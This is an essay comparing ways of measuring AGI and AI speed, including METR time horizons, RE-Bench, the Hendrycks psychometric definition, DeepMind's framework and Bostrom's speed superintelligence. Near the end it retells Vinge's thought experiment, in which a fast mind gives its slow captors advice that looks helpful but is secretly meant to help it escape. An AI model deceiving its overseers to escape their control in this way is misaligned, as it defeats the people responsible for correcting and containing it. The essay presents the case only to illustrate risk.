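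Ngo replied that this example mixes up two tasks. If the task is to spend a month on new lidar research, it already requires a 1-month AGI under the framework. If the task is to answer the particular questions this expert has been studying, the comparison is unfair because it uses questions chosen to suit the expert. Ngo added that GPT-4 would probably know many things about lidar in general that the expert didn't.

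Byrnes then sharpened the objection by comparing two one-month tasks. He thought language models might soon be able to summarise a 10,000-page book, if they couldn't already, but that original lidar research would remain beyond them without new algorithms. He suggested that summarising is easier partly because a machine can work on many pages in parallel, whereas a researcher has to build each idea on earlier ones.

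Ngo accepted that machines wouldn't master all one-month tasks at once. He claimed only that they would master them closer together in time than someone without the framework would expect. He also thought Byrnes underestimated how hard the summary was. He expected machines to produce a passable one soon, but to take much longer to match what a median expert produces in a month, because a good summary also explores a rich set of connected concepts.

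This reply weakens the example more than the objection. If a good summary is hard because it requires new concepts, then the need for new concepts makes a task hard, and the month is only a rough sign of how many the task needs. Ngo's own reasons for caring about length are more practical. Staying coherent over a long period is difficult even for people, long tasks take a language model further from anything in its training data, and training on long tasks uses more computation and real time. These reasons apply to almost any long task.

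### METR's time horizon

METR measures something similar to t, mainly for software. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs for the task. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the human's time serves as the measure of difficulty.

METR first collects tasks of very different lengths. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* (2025), the original suite combined three sets, one of which had 66 single-step tasks that take a software developer one to 30 seconds. At the long end, *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), an article in Gary Marcus's newsletter, describes a task to write code that matches payments across time zones and currencies without processing any payment twice. The instructions for that task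 are 3,000 words long.

METR then pays skilled people to do the tasks and records how long they take. The payment code took them 23 hours and 37 minutes on average. METR uses an estimate when it has no measured time for a task.

Next, the AI model attempts the same tasks, and a program checks whether each result is correct. This gives a success rate for each task. Models usually do well on tasks that take people a few minutes and badly on tasks that take people days, so METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which falls smoothly from 100% towards zero as the human time rises. One way to write the curve is

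p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes people time t, and k controls how steeply that chance falls. When t equals h, the fraction is 1/2, so h is the 50% time horizon. If h is 12 hours and k is 0.6, the model has a 50% chance on a 12-hour task, a 40% chance on a 24-hour task and an 80% chance on a task of about 70 minutes.

Those example values are close to METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces METR's data as of 6 October 2026, gives the following figures, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

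| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes (21 to 105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3 to 13.6) | 66 minutes (32 to 132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes (27 to 170) |

At a 50% success rate, Opus 4.6 has twice the time horizon of GPT-5.2. At 80%, it is ahead by four minutes, which is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. So whether AI progressed a lot or hardly at all that winter depends on which success rate the reader cares about. Someone who can easily check the result and try again might care about the 50% figure. An accountant filing a client's taxes would care about the 80% figure, and would probably want a much higher success rate.

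These numbers also allow a rough check of Ngo's 100t claim. A hundredth of 12 hours is about seven minutes, and the fitted curve gives Opus 4.6 a 94% chance of success on software tasks that take a skilled person that long. That is good, but it is hard to call it far better than any human. The check isn't quite fair, because a 12-hour horizon on software is a lower standard than 12-hour AGI. A system that beat most experts given 12 hours on most cognitive tasks might make far fewer small mistakes.

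### Results at the edge of the test

The horizon has grown quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023.

By then, the suite had few tasks left that the models couldn't do. METR needs such tasks to find the point where a model's success rate drops to 50%. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones in the suite, so METR could say with some confidence that its time horizon was above five hours but could barely say how far above. David Rein of METR wrote on Twitter, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the suite as nearly saturated,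 although METR had expanded it only a month earlier.

On *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes new results, METR lists an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a time horizon of at least 16 hours, but warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it uses. In June 2026, METR published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and described them as not robust.

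The choice of tasks matters even for weaker models. When METR enlarged the suite in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The new tasks also shortened the estimated doubling time from 165 days to 131. Long tasks are a particular problem because there are few of them and timing people on them is expensive. The enlarged suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five.

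In November 2026 METR released results on a harder suite, described by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Citing the technology news site The Information, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week (roughly 40 hours), and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, had forecast a median of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Progress has therefore been near the fast end of that forecast, although the old and new suites aren't strictly comparable.

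The November tests also included work that a program can't easily grade. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are decent evidence for Byrnes's side of the argument with Ngo. An expert could presumably draft an evaluation in no more time than the longest software tasks take, yet the models failed at evaluation design while completing much of the software work. The results don't support Byrnes's stronger claim that original research will remain beyond language models, which would take a much longer record of failure to establish.

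### What a 16-hour horizon means

A model with a 16-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take skilled people 16 hours. Its score would be the same whether it needed twenty minutes or three days to do them. Like the time horizon, t-AGI doesn't account for how long the machine takes, so forecasters who want to know when AI will speed up research add separate conditions on speed and cost.

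How much the model can think before it answers still affects the result. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) puts the model's 50% horizon at very roughly 15 to 40 minutes without "chain of thought", the intermediate reasoning that a language model writes out before answering. The tests differ from METR's, so the ratio between 40 minutes and a work week doesn't mean much. But much of the model's ability on long tasks clearly depends on being able to take many steps.

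The horizon also depends on which people METR times. Its testers are skilled but usually new to the code they work on. Naam (2026) notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that a specialist in the area could be up to ten times faster. If a specialist needs 1.6 hours for a task that takes METR's testers 16, a company that employs the specialist would reasonably put the model's horizon at 1.6 hours.

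METR's tasks differ from ordinary work in other ways. *Against the METR graph* (Witkin, 2026) quotes METR's own list: a program can mark every task, nobody else is involved, resources are rarely scarce and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. Witkin also objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people. He concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That goes too far, because models that progressed from five-hour programming tasks in 2025 to week-long ones in 2026 have become more useful to programmers, even if the exact numbers are wrong.

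Data from inside AI companies give a better idea of how wrong they might be. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks on their own. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. That implies a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours, compared with about a work week on METR's tasks. The success rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

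At 80% success, Naam calculates a horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and broken tools, and about nine minutes at Google. He says estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google. However, he extrapolates those estimates from a general index of AI capabilities, which may account for some of the gap. He reads METR's chart as giving Claude Mythos Preview, an older model, an 80% horizon of four hours. That is 15 times OpenAI's figure, and most of the difference could come from comparing models with newcomers instead of specialists.

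Naam is probably right that the chart overstates what AI can do in a real workplace. His claim that the gap is growing matters more for forecasts, because a constant 15-fold gap would delay reaching a given horizon by only about four doublings, or 14 months at the latest rate, while a growing gap could delay it by many years.

### How Ngo's forecasts turned out

In 2023 Ngo thought that existing systems were 1-second AGIs and close to being 1-minute AGIs, and that 1-hour AGIs were a couple of years away. METR later estimated GPT-4's time horizon on software at four minutes, which fits his view of existing systems fairly well. Claude Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 49 minutes in November 2025, so his 1-hour forecast was roughly right for software. But his definition covers most cognitive tasks, including therapy and medical diagnosis, and METR's numbers don't show that AI beats most experts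 at those.

He also listed specific predictions for the end of 2025, each of which he considered more likely than not. One was that AI would beat any human at any computer task that a typical white-collar worker can do in ten minutes. This was almost certainly wrong. METR's curve for Opus 4.5 implies a 93% success rate on ten-minute software tasks, the kind of task that models do best, and a model that fails 7% of those tasks doesn't beat every human at all of them.

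Ngo also predicted that AI would design, code and distribute whole apps by itself, except for the most complex ones. A five-hour horizon on software tasks makes it plausible that a model could code small apps, but it doesn't show that a model could distribute them without help. He expected the best humans to still be better at pursuing a plan over several days. On METR's evidence he was right, since GPT-5.2 had a horizon of less than six hours in December 2025.

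Asked in the comments about the pace of progress, Ngo guessed in 2023 that t would grow tenfold every 1.5 years, and said that more careful work could persuade him to double or halve that figure. Tenfold growth every 1.5 years means doubling about every 5.4 months. His rough guess was surprisingly close to METR's estimate of 131 days, or about 4.3 months.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disagreed with Ngo about the shape of the curve. He expected growth to start slowly and then accelerate, partly because AI that was good at 2,000-second tasks (about half an hour) would generalise quickly to longer ones, and partly because it would speed up AI research. The estimated doubling time fell from a little over six months between 2019 and 2025 to 3.6 months, which is consistent with his view. Some of that drop could also come from noise and from METR's new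 tasks, which shortened the estimate in January. Lee warned that the apparent acceleration up to Opus 4.6 might be only a statistical artifact, because the estimate for that model was so uncertain.

### Giving people and machines the same time

*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from METR, limited the machine's time as well as the human's. It gave human experts and AI agents the same seven problems in machine-learning research, such as making code run faster on a graphics chip. Each problem came with a working but poor solution. The score measured improvement, with zero for the starting solution and one for a strong reference solution. The human results came from 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts.

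With a total of two hours per problem, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the best agents. With 32 hours, spread over separate attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent.

The agents took an early lead because they could produce and test solutions more than ten times faster than people and already knew a great deal about machine learning. An agent could try dozens of ideas and keep the best one in the time an expert might spend reading the code, which could take up much of the first two hours. One agent wrote code for a graphics chip that ran faster than any of the experts' code.

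The experts gained more from additional time than the agents did. A person who works on a problem for eight hours learns why the first ideas failed and can then choose better ones. The agents of 2024 were poor at this, and did better when they divided a long period into many short attempts. Repeated attempts help less and less once the easy ideas are gone, because the agent keeps producing similar ones. A machine that tries ideas ten times faster than a person will win a short contest but can lose a long one if its ideas don't improve.

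The best agents in these results used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview, so the results are out of date as a measure of what agents can do. METR returned to the question in 2026 with an experiment that limits money instead of hours. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* (2026) reports that METR calls the budget at which people and an AI agent achieve the same improvement an "expenditure horizon". The agent is better value below that budget, and the person is better value above it.

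METR studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have reduced the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two. METR used interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates to calculate that each further 1% reduction takes about 16 hours of human work, much of it spent on ideas that fail. At $150 an hour, that work costs roughly $2,500.

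Six AI models then tried to improve on the record from March 2026, each with up to $10,000 per run for computing and operating costs. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 improved the record by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

At METR's estimated rate for humans, $10,000 would buy an improvement of about 4%, well over twice the best agent's result. METR considers this rate very uncertain, and it excludes the volunteers' computing time, so the real difference could be smaller. Still, as in RE-Bench, agents are good value on a small budget, but people do better on a larger one. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, but that many weren't very original.

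## A psychometric definition that scores speed

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) makes speed one of ten abilities that a system must have, whereas neither t-AGI nor METR's time horizon requires a machine to be fast. The paper defines AGI as an AI that at least matches the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult, meaning the range of things the adult can do and how well the adult does them. A system scores between 0% and 100%, and only 100% counts as AGI.

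The ten abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory in psychometrics, the measurement of mental abilities. Psychologists built this theory over about a century by giving people many tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people do well. For example, people who are quick to spot a letter in a page of text also tend to be quick to compare two columns of numbers, so both tests probably draw on the same ability. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as processing speed below it, and many narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests now follow it.

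Hendrycks and colleagues test narrow abilities because a system can often complete a complicated task by using a strength to make up for a weakness. For example, a student with a poor memory might pass a history exam by writing well, but would fail a test on dates alone.

### Ten domains, ten points each

Each of the ten domains is worth 10% of the total. Hendrycks and colleagues graded GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025.

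| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | recognising letters, comprehension, composition, correct usage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | solving unfamiliar problems, planning, inferring what others believe | 0% | 7% |
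| Working memory | holding and changing words, sounds and images in mind | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | learning new things and keeping them | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | producing ideas fluently, recalling facts without inventing them | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | understanding and making images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | speech, voice, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
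| Speed | doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Within a domain, a system earns points by passing thresholds. Science is worth two points, and a system gets both if it is proficient in at least two of physics, chemistry and biology. A top mark in the American Advanced Placement exams shows proficiency if the system hasn't memorised the answers. Speech recognition is worth four points. A system earns two if it gets fewer than 5.83% of the words wrong in clean recordings, and two more if it gets fewer than 12.69% wrong in noisy ones. Hendrycks and colleagues describe both figures as human level.

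The reference human is more accomplished than "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100% represents somebody who has mastered everything they test, which takes more than a college degree. Many graduates would lose points on calculus or musical rhythm. But a system doesn't need the combined expertise of all educated people, any physical skill or a low price to score 100%. It could therefore do so without being able to replace a tax lawyer, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't offer the score as a forecast of automation.

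The definition also doesn't include an automatic test. It describes the tasks, and anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for companies to train their models on the exact questions, but two graders can reach different totals. Even the published total for GPT-5 has changed, from the 58% quoted in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) to 57% in the latest version of the definition. A difference of one or two points between models probably means nothing.

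### The ten speed tests

The speed domain has ten tests, each worth one point.

| Test | Example of a task | GPT-4 and GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | find a bell in a crowded picture | 0% |
| Comparing | spot the names that differ between two lists | 0% |
| Reading | read a passage for 60 seconds, then explain a word from it | 1% |
| Writing | copy as much of a passage as possible in 60 seconds | 1% |
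| Arithmetic | multiply 9 by 10 by 11, or sort five numbers | 1% |
| Simple reaction time | say "beep" on hearing the letter Q | 0% |
| Choice reaction time | report whether an arrow points left or right | 0% |
| Inspection time | find the one character that differs between two strings | 0% |
| Comparison speed | choose the larger of 5.11 and 5.9 | 0% |
| Pointer fluency | close all the tabs in a browser window with a mouse | 0% |

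A system earns the point if it is at least as fast as the average well-educated adult on the same task. Time it spends "thinking" before answering counts against it. The system can use a virtual mouse, since the definition doesn't require a body.

To measure reading speed, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest timing how long a model takes to start its answer after receiving 100,000 tokens, or about 75,000 words. A person who reads 250 words a minute would need five hours, so a model could take several hours and still pass. Because this measurement doesn't check comprehension, the example task ends with a question.

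Language models read and write much faster than people, yet GPT-4 and GPT-5 each scored only 3% out of 10% for speed. Several of the other speed tests use pictures, sound or a mouse. The version of GPT-4 that was graded couldn't handle images or audio, and GPT-5 could but was slow. GPT-5 also often spends a long time in its "thinking" mode, which helps with a hard geometry problem but is a disadvantage when it has to say which of two numbers is larger.

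Reaction time is difficult for a different reason. A person typically presses a button about a quarter of a second after seeing a flash. A model used over the internet has to receive the request, process it and send a reply, which can take longer than that even if the reply is a single letter. Writing fast doesn't help much, because the delay comes before the first word.

The zeros don't show how far the models were from passing, because a model that is 10% slower than a person gets the same zero as one that can't attempt the task. Some of the tasks involve only text, such as finding the youngest person in a list of four, and GPT-4 could presumably do those in a few seconds.

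It is also unclear whether these tests measure intelligence in a machine. Psychologists time people on simple tasks partly because people who are quick at them tend to do somewhat better on difficult ones. There is no reason to expect this of computers, since a pocket calculator responds faster than any language model but can do far less. Running the same model on faster chips could raise its score by several points, though it would have learned nothing. The extra speed would still matter to someone who wants to hold a conversation with it.

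### How much speed counts

AGI under this definition requires a score of 100%, and a system with no credit for speed can reach at most 90%. The rule is as strict as the one for HLMI. A system that passed everything except the mouse test would score 99% and would not count as AGI.

A very slow system could lose more than ten points. Long-term memory retrieval includes six points for fluency, which Hendrycks and colleagues define as the speed and ease of producing ideas. Auditory processing includes one point for conversation without long delays. If a grader withheld those seven points as well, the system's maximum score would be 83%.

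Speed beyond the human level earns no extra points. A system that reads as fast as an average adult gets one point for reading, and so does a system that reads a thousand times faster. Faster hardware can raise the score indirectly, because the system can do more thinking in the time a test allows and may then pass tests it used to fail. Once it has passed them all, its score stays at 100% however much faster it gets.

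The speed domain also covers only simple tasks. A system might pass all ten tests and still take a month to complete a tax return that an accountant finishes in an afternoon. So even a perfect speed score is a poor predictor of how long a system will take to do real work.

The 10% weight is somewhat arbitrary, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. They weighted the domains equally to favour breadth, and accept that other weightings could be reasonable. Their speed domain draws on three broad abilities that CHC theory treats separately: processing speed, reaction and decision speed, and, to a lesser extent, the speed of physical movements. If they had kept these as three domains, there would be twelve, and a system that earned no credit for speed could score at most 75%.

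Including speed makes little difference to the scores of the two graded models. If the speed domain were removed and the other nine were rescaled to total 100%, GPT-4 would still score 27% and GPT-5 would score 60%.

A more serious problem is that all missing points count the same in a single total. Suppose one system gets full marks for everything except speed, and another gets full marks for everything except long-term memory storage. Both score 90%. The first could do excellent work, but slowly. The second would soon forget every conversation, which Hendrycks and colleagues call "a form of 'amnesia'". They compare a mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power. Adding up the scores poorly reflects that limit, so they recommend publishing the score for each domain alongside the total.

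*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* also criticises averages for letting strong domains make up for weak ones, and recalculates the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5 to account for this. Majumdar's comparison of averages with near-universal scores led to a similar choice. One extreme alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten domain scores and takes the tenth root. It would give GPT-5 zero, because the model scores zero for memory storage. That seems too harsh for a model with full marks in mathematics. Strong domains can't make up for weak ones when a system must score 100% to count as an AGI, but they still can when the average is used to measure progress towards AGI.

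### Scores for newer models

In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still gave totals only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. This is unfortunate because prominent claims that AGI had arrived followed the next month. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there" after the company released GPT-6 Astra, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, also said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man specified a definition or a test.

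To meet the psychometric definition, Astra would have to earn every point, including the seven speed points that GPT-5 missed and the ten for long-term memory storage. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought it unlikely that any system would do so within a year. Results from other tests can't show whether Astra has, but some provide evidence about its speed. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra took about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, compared with 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, and had a higher success rate (72.6% against 65.7%). But without a human time for the same tasks, nobody can tell whether Astra would earn the point for using a mouse.

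AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* sorts the remaining gaps by whether they need ordinary engineering, a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models, or a shift that reshapes the whole field. The missing speed points seem to need mostly ordinary engineering, since faster chips, faster image processing and shorter deliberation over easy questions would all help. Memory storage is probably harder, since both graded models scored zero on it, leaving no trend to extrapolate.

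### Google DeepMind's cognitive framework

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach but leaves speed out of its list of abilities. This Google DeepMind framework divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. Generation includes controlling a body or a robot, which Hendrycks and colleagues exclude.

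Evaluators would give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to the AI and to a large sample of people. For each faculty, they would then report the percentage of people the AI outperforms. The framework has no total score. The sample would represent the adult population in characteristics such as age and sex, but include only adults who have finished at least upper secondary school. This sample sets a lower bar than a well-educated adult would, and it differs from the one used for the *Levels of AGI* percentiles, which count only people with the skill in question.

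Burnell and colleagues describe three possible profiles. A system below the median in any faculty would probably struggle with some real-world tasks. A system above the median in all ten faculties would match at least half of the sample in each. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten would match almost anyone in the sample at almost anything.

The middle profile is harder to achieve than it sounds. Half of people are above the median in any one faculty, but only one in 1,024 would be above it in all ten if the faculties were unrelated. The actual share is higher because people who are good at one tend to be good at others, but a system with this profile would still be more of an all-rounder than most people it is compared with.

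Burnell and colleagues agree that speed matters. A self-driving car has to identify a hazard in time to brake, and a system that fixes a bug in a minute is far more useful to a programmer than one that takes six hours. Speed is partly cognitive, because a good strategy gets to the answer sooner, but it also depends on hardware and network connections. For this reason, they don't count speed as a faculty and instead recommend measuring it across all ten faculties.

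This seems the better approach for judging the value of a speed advantage. It would measure how long a system takes to solve a hard problem as well as how quickly it reacts to a flash, and it would distinguish human speed from a thousand times human speed. Its weakness is that Burnell and colleagues set no minimum speed. A system could beat the median in every faculty while taking a week over each question, and the profile wouldn't show this unless the evaluators also published the times.

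Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier proposals, including the Hendrycks definition, for covering too little of human cognition and lacking robust comparisons with people. The second criticism is partly fair. The Hendrycks speech thresholds have a human basis, but in visual reasoning a system must exceed 80% on each of five benchmarks, and it would be surprising if a well-educated adult scored exactly 80% on all five. The Hendrycks definition is cruder, but people can already use it, whereas Burnell and colleagues have not yet produced any scores. Their published profiles describe imaginary systems, and they say good tests are still lacking for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition.

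### Speed of adaptation instead

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, reject both the human standard and the list of abilities in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They argue that human cognition isn't general, because evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, such as walking and recognising objects. They say people feel general only because they can't see their blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but ordinary chess programs beat him easily, so on this view he is good only compared with other humans, who are bad at chess.

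They therefore mark the Hendrycks definition "Not Consistent" in their table, because it is presented as describing general intelligence but measures a specialised kind. They also consider it too narrow, since many useful tasks are beyond any human. They don't want a longer list either, because the number of possible skills is practically unlimited and testing them one by one would never end.

Their alternative is "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which a system has if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. The measure is how quickly the system learns new tasks, and it needn't know everything at the start. They expect a system that only folds proteins to be better at that than one that also folds laundry, so they allow the system to consist of several specialists.

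Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, objected to the claim about humans when LeCun made it in 2025, and Elon Musk agreed with him. Hassabis said LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act well in every possible environment. He argued that a brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They are right, but the same is true of any machine, so their argument would rule out calling anything "general".

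Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that their definition doesn't depend on the word "general". They call humans the only existing example of general intelligence, but they also state that their definition is about human-level AI. Replacing "general" with "human-level" wouldn't change any of their tests or scores. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate this reply and argue that words matter when they name a field's goal. That is a reasonable objection to making human-level AI the goal, but it doesn't show that the measurement is inconsistent. People may want to know when machines match them even if nobody should be aiming for it.

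Another answer is that the psychometric tests already cover learning. Long-term memory storage, a tenth of the total score, is the ability to keep learning from experience. On-the-spot reasoning includes four points for working out hidden rules and one for adapting to feedback. The Wisconsin Card Sorting test measures this adaptation by having people work out a sorting rule when they are told only "right" or "wrong". GPT-5 scored zero on both memory storage and adaptation. So the definition counts slow or absent learning as a major weakness, but it gives no extra credit for learning faster than humans.

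Speed of adaptation is also harder to measure than Goldfeder and colleagues suggest. An evaluator still has to choose the new tasks, decide how well the system must do them and specify what it may know beforehand. Goldfeder and colleagues include tasks beyond human ability only if they have "utility", but leave others to define that term. Majumdar's explicit list of tasks, weights and budgets would fill these gaps.

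The results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts an AI into unfamiliar games without instructions, show how much depends on such choices. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, GPT-6 Astra needed 51.7% fewer actions per level than human players on average. It scored 99.9% with software that kept its reasoning between moves, but 62.7% on the standard set-up, which, according to Business Standard, removes that reasoning after every move. By one reasonable measure, Astra already adapts faster than people. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, says this doesn't prove that Astra is an AGI, because the games are closed worlds with fixed rules.

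A model can also need fewer actions than a person and still take longer. A person who needs 100 moves at two seconds each finishes in 200 seconds. A model that learns more from each move might need only 48, but if it computes for ten seconds before each one, it takes 480 seconds. Which of them adapts faster depends on whether moves or minutes are scarce. A robot that breaks something with every mistake should minimise moves, while a system responding to a new computer virus should minimise time.

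Fast learning also matters less for software than for people because, as with the robot plumber, the owner has to train only the first copy. A fast learner would have the advantage where the work keeps changing or each customer wants something slightly different. For stable work, the trained system's skill and speed are likely to matter more than how long it took to learn.

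## Running the same mind faster

A machine that matched people at every task could still surpass them by running faster. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a machine a "speed superintelligence". Pablo's *Speed superintelligence*, a wiki entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines it as a system that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the book, lists two other forms, a "collective superintelligence" that combines many smaller minds and a "quality superintelligence" that can do intellectual work people in practice can't.

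Bostrom's simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a program that copies the workings of a biological brain. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes him as writing that an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. These figures are about right. A four-hour afternoon at 10,000 times human speed amounts to 40,000 hours, or four and a half years without sleep. But Bostrom also says that a falling teacup would seem to take several hours to reach the carpet, and at that speed a fall of one metre would seem to take only about an hour and a quarter.

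### From fast components to fast thought

AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* repeats Bostrom's reasons for expecting machines to be so fast. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second, which is ten million times faster. Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres a second or less, while optical links carry them at the speed of light, about 2.5 million times faster. The gap in signal speed may be even wider, because *The largest cognitive systems will be optoelectronic* (2018) puts the typical speed in the cortex at roughly two metres a second.

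Bostrom infers that anything the brain does in under a second can use at most about a hundred operations in sequence, and perhaps only a few dozen. The brain makes up for this by doing many operations in parallel. A machine could do the same, and could also run long sequences of operations that would take a brain far too long.

As with Gubrud's argument from signal speeds, component speed isn't enough, because the number of steps per thought also matters:

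speed-up = (machine steps per second ÷ brain steps per second) × (brain steps per thought ÷ machine steps per thought)

If a machine performs each step ten million times faster than a brain, and both need the same number of steps, the machine thinks ten million times faster. That advantage disappears if the machine needs ten million times as many steps.

*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superhuman AI, argues that even if a machine needed a thousand sequential transistor operations to do the work of a single neural spike, it would still think 10,000 times faster than a person. The page presents this as a point about what is physically possible, and leaves out the computation that decides whether a neuron fires. It is a good argument that physics permits very fast minds, but it is little help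 in predicting the speed of any particular AI, since developers don't build AI by replacing each neuron with the shortest possible circuit.

Programmers can also reduce the number of steps. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) cites a production-planning benchmark on which performance improved by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003. Better hardware contributed a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000.

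### A faster mind and a better mind

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge distinguishes a mind that is merely fast, which he calls "weak superhumanity", from one that is better. He asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. Over several years of the prisoner's time, he argues, the prisoner could surely come up with advice that seemed helpful to the captors but would lead to an escape. So even weak superhumanity could be dangerous, although Vinge guesses that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time (three weeks would feel like nearly 60,000 years to it).

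"Strong superhumanity" would require more than speed. Vinge's example is a dog's mind running very fast. At a million times normal speed, it would live through a thousand years in less than nine hours, but he doubts that this would produce any human insight. Hutter (2012) similarly observes in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster. Bostrom has written on the website Edge that better architectures and learning algorithms may matter more than processing speed.

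The distinction is less clear in practice, because extra time to think can improve the answer. Hutter uses games as examples. A good tic-tac-toe player already plays perfectly, so a faster one can only reach the same moves sooner. In chess, a faster program can examine more positions before its clock runs out and will usually find better moves. Yorick Wilks (2019), a computer scientist and critic of Bostrom, finds it hard to relate speed as such to any advance in a program's intelligence, and says that enough parallelism can always increase raw speed. His point about intelligence is too strong for chess and for language models, which can handle much longer tasks when they have time to reason. But extra speed improves answers only when the method uses it well. The agents in RE-Bench had plenty of attempts and still fell behind people because their ideas didn't improve enough.

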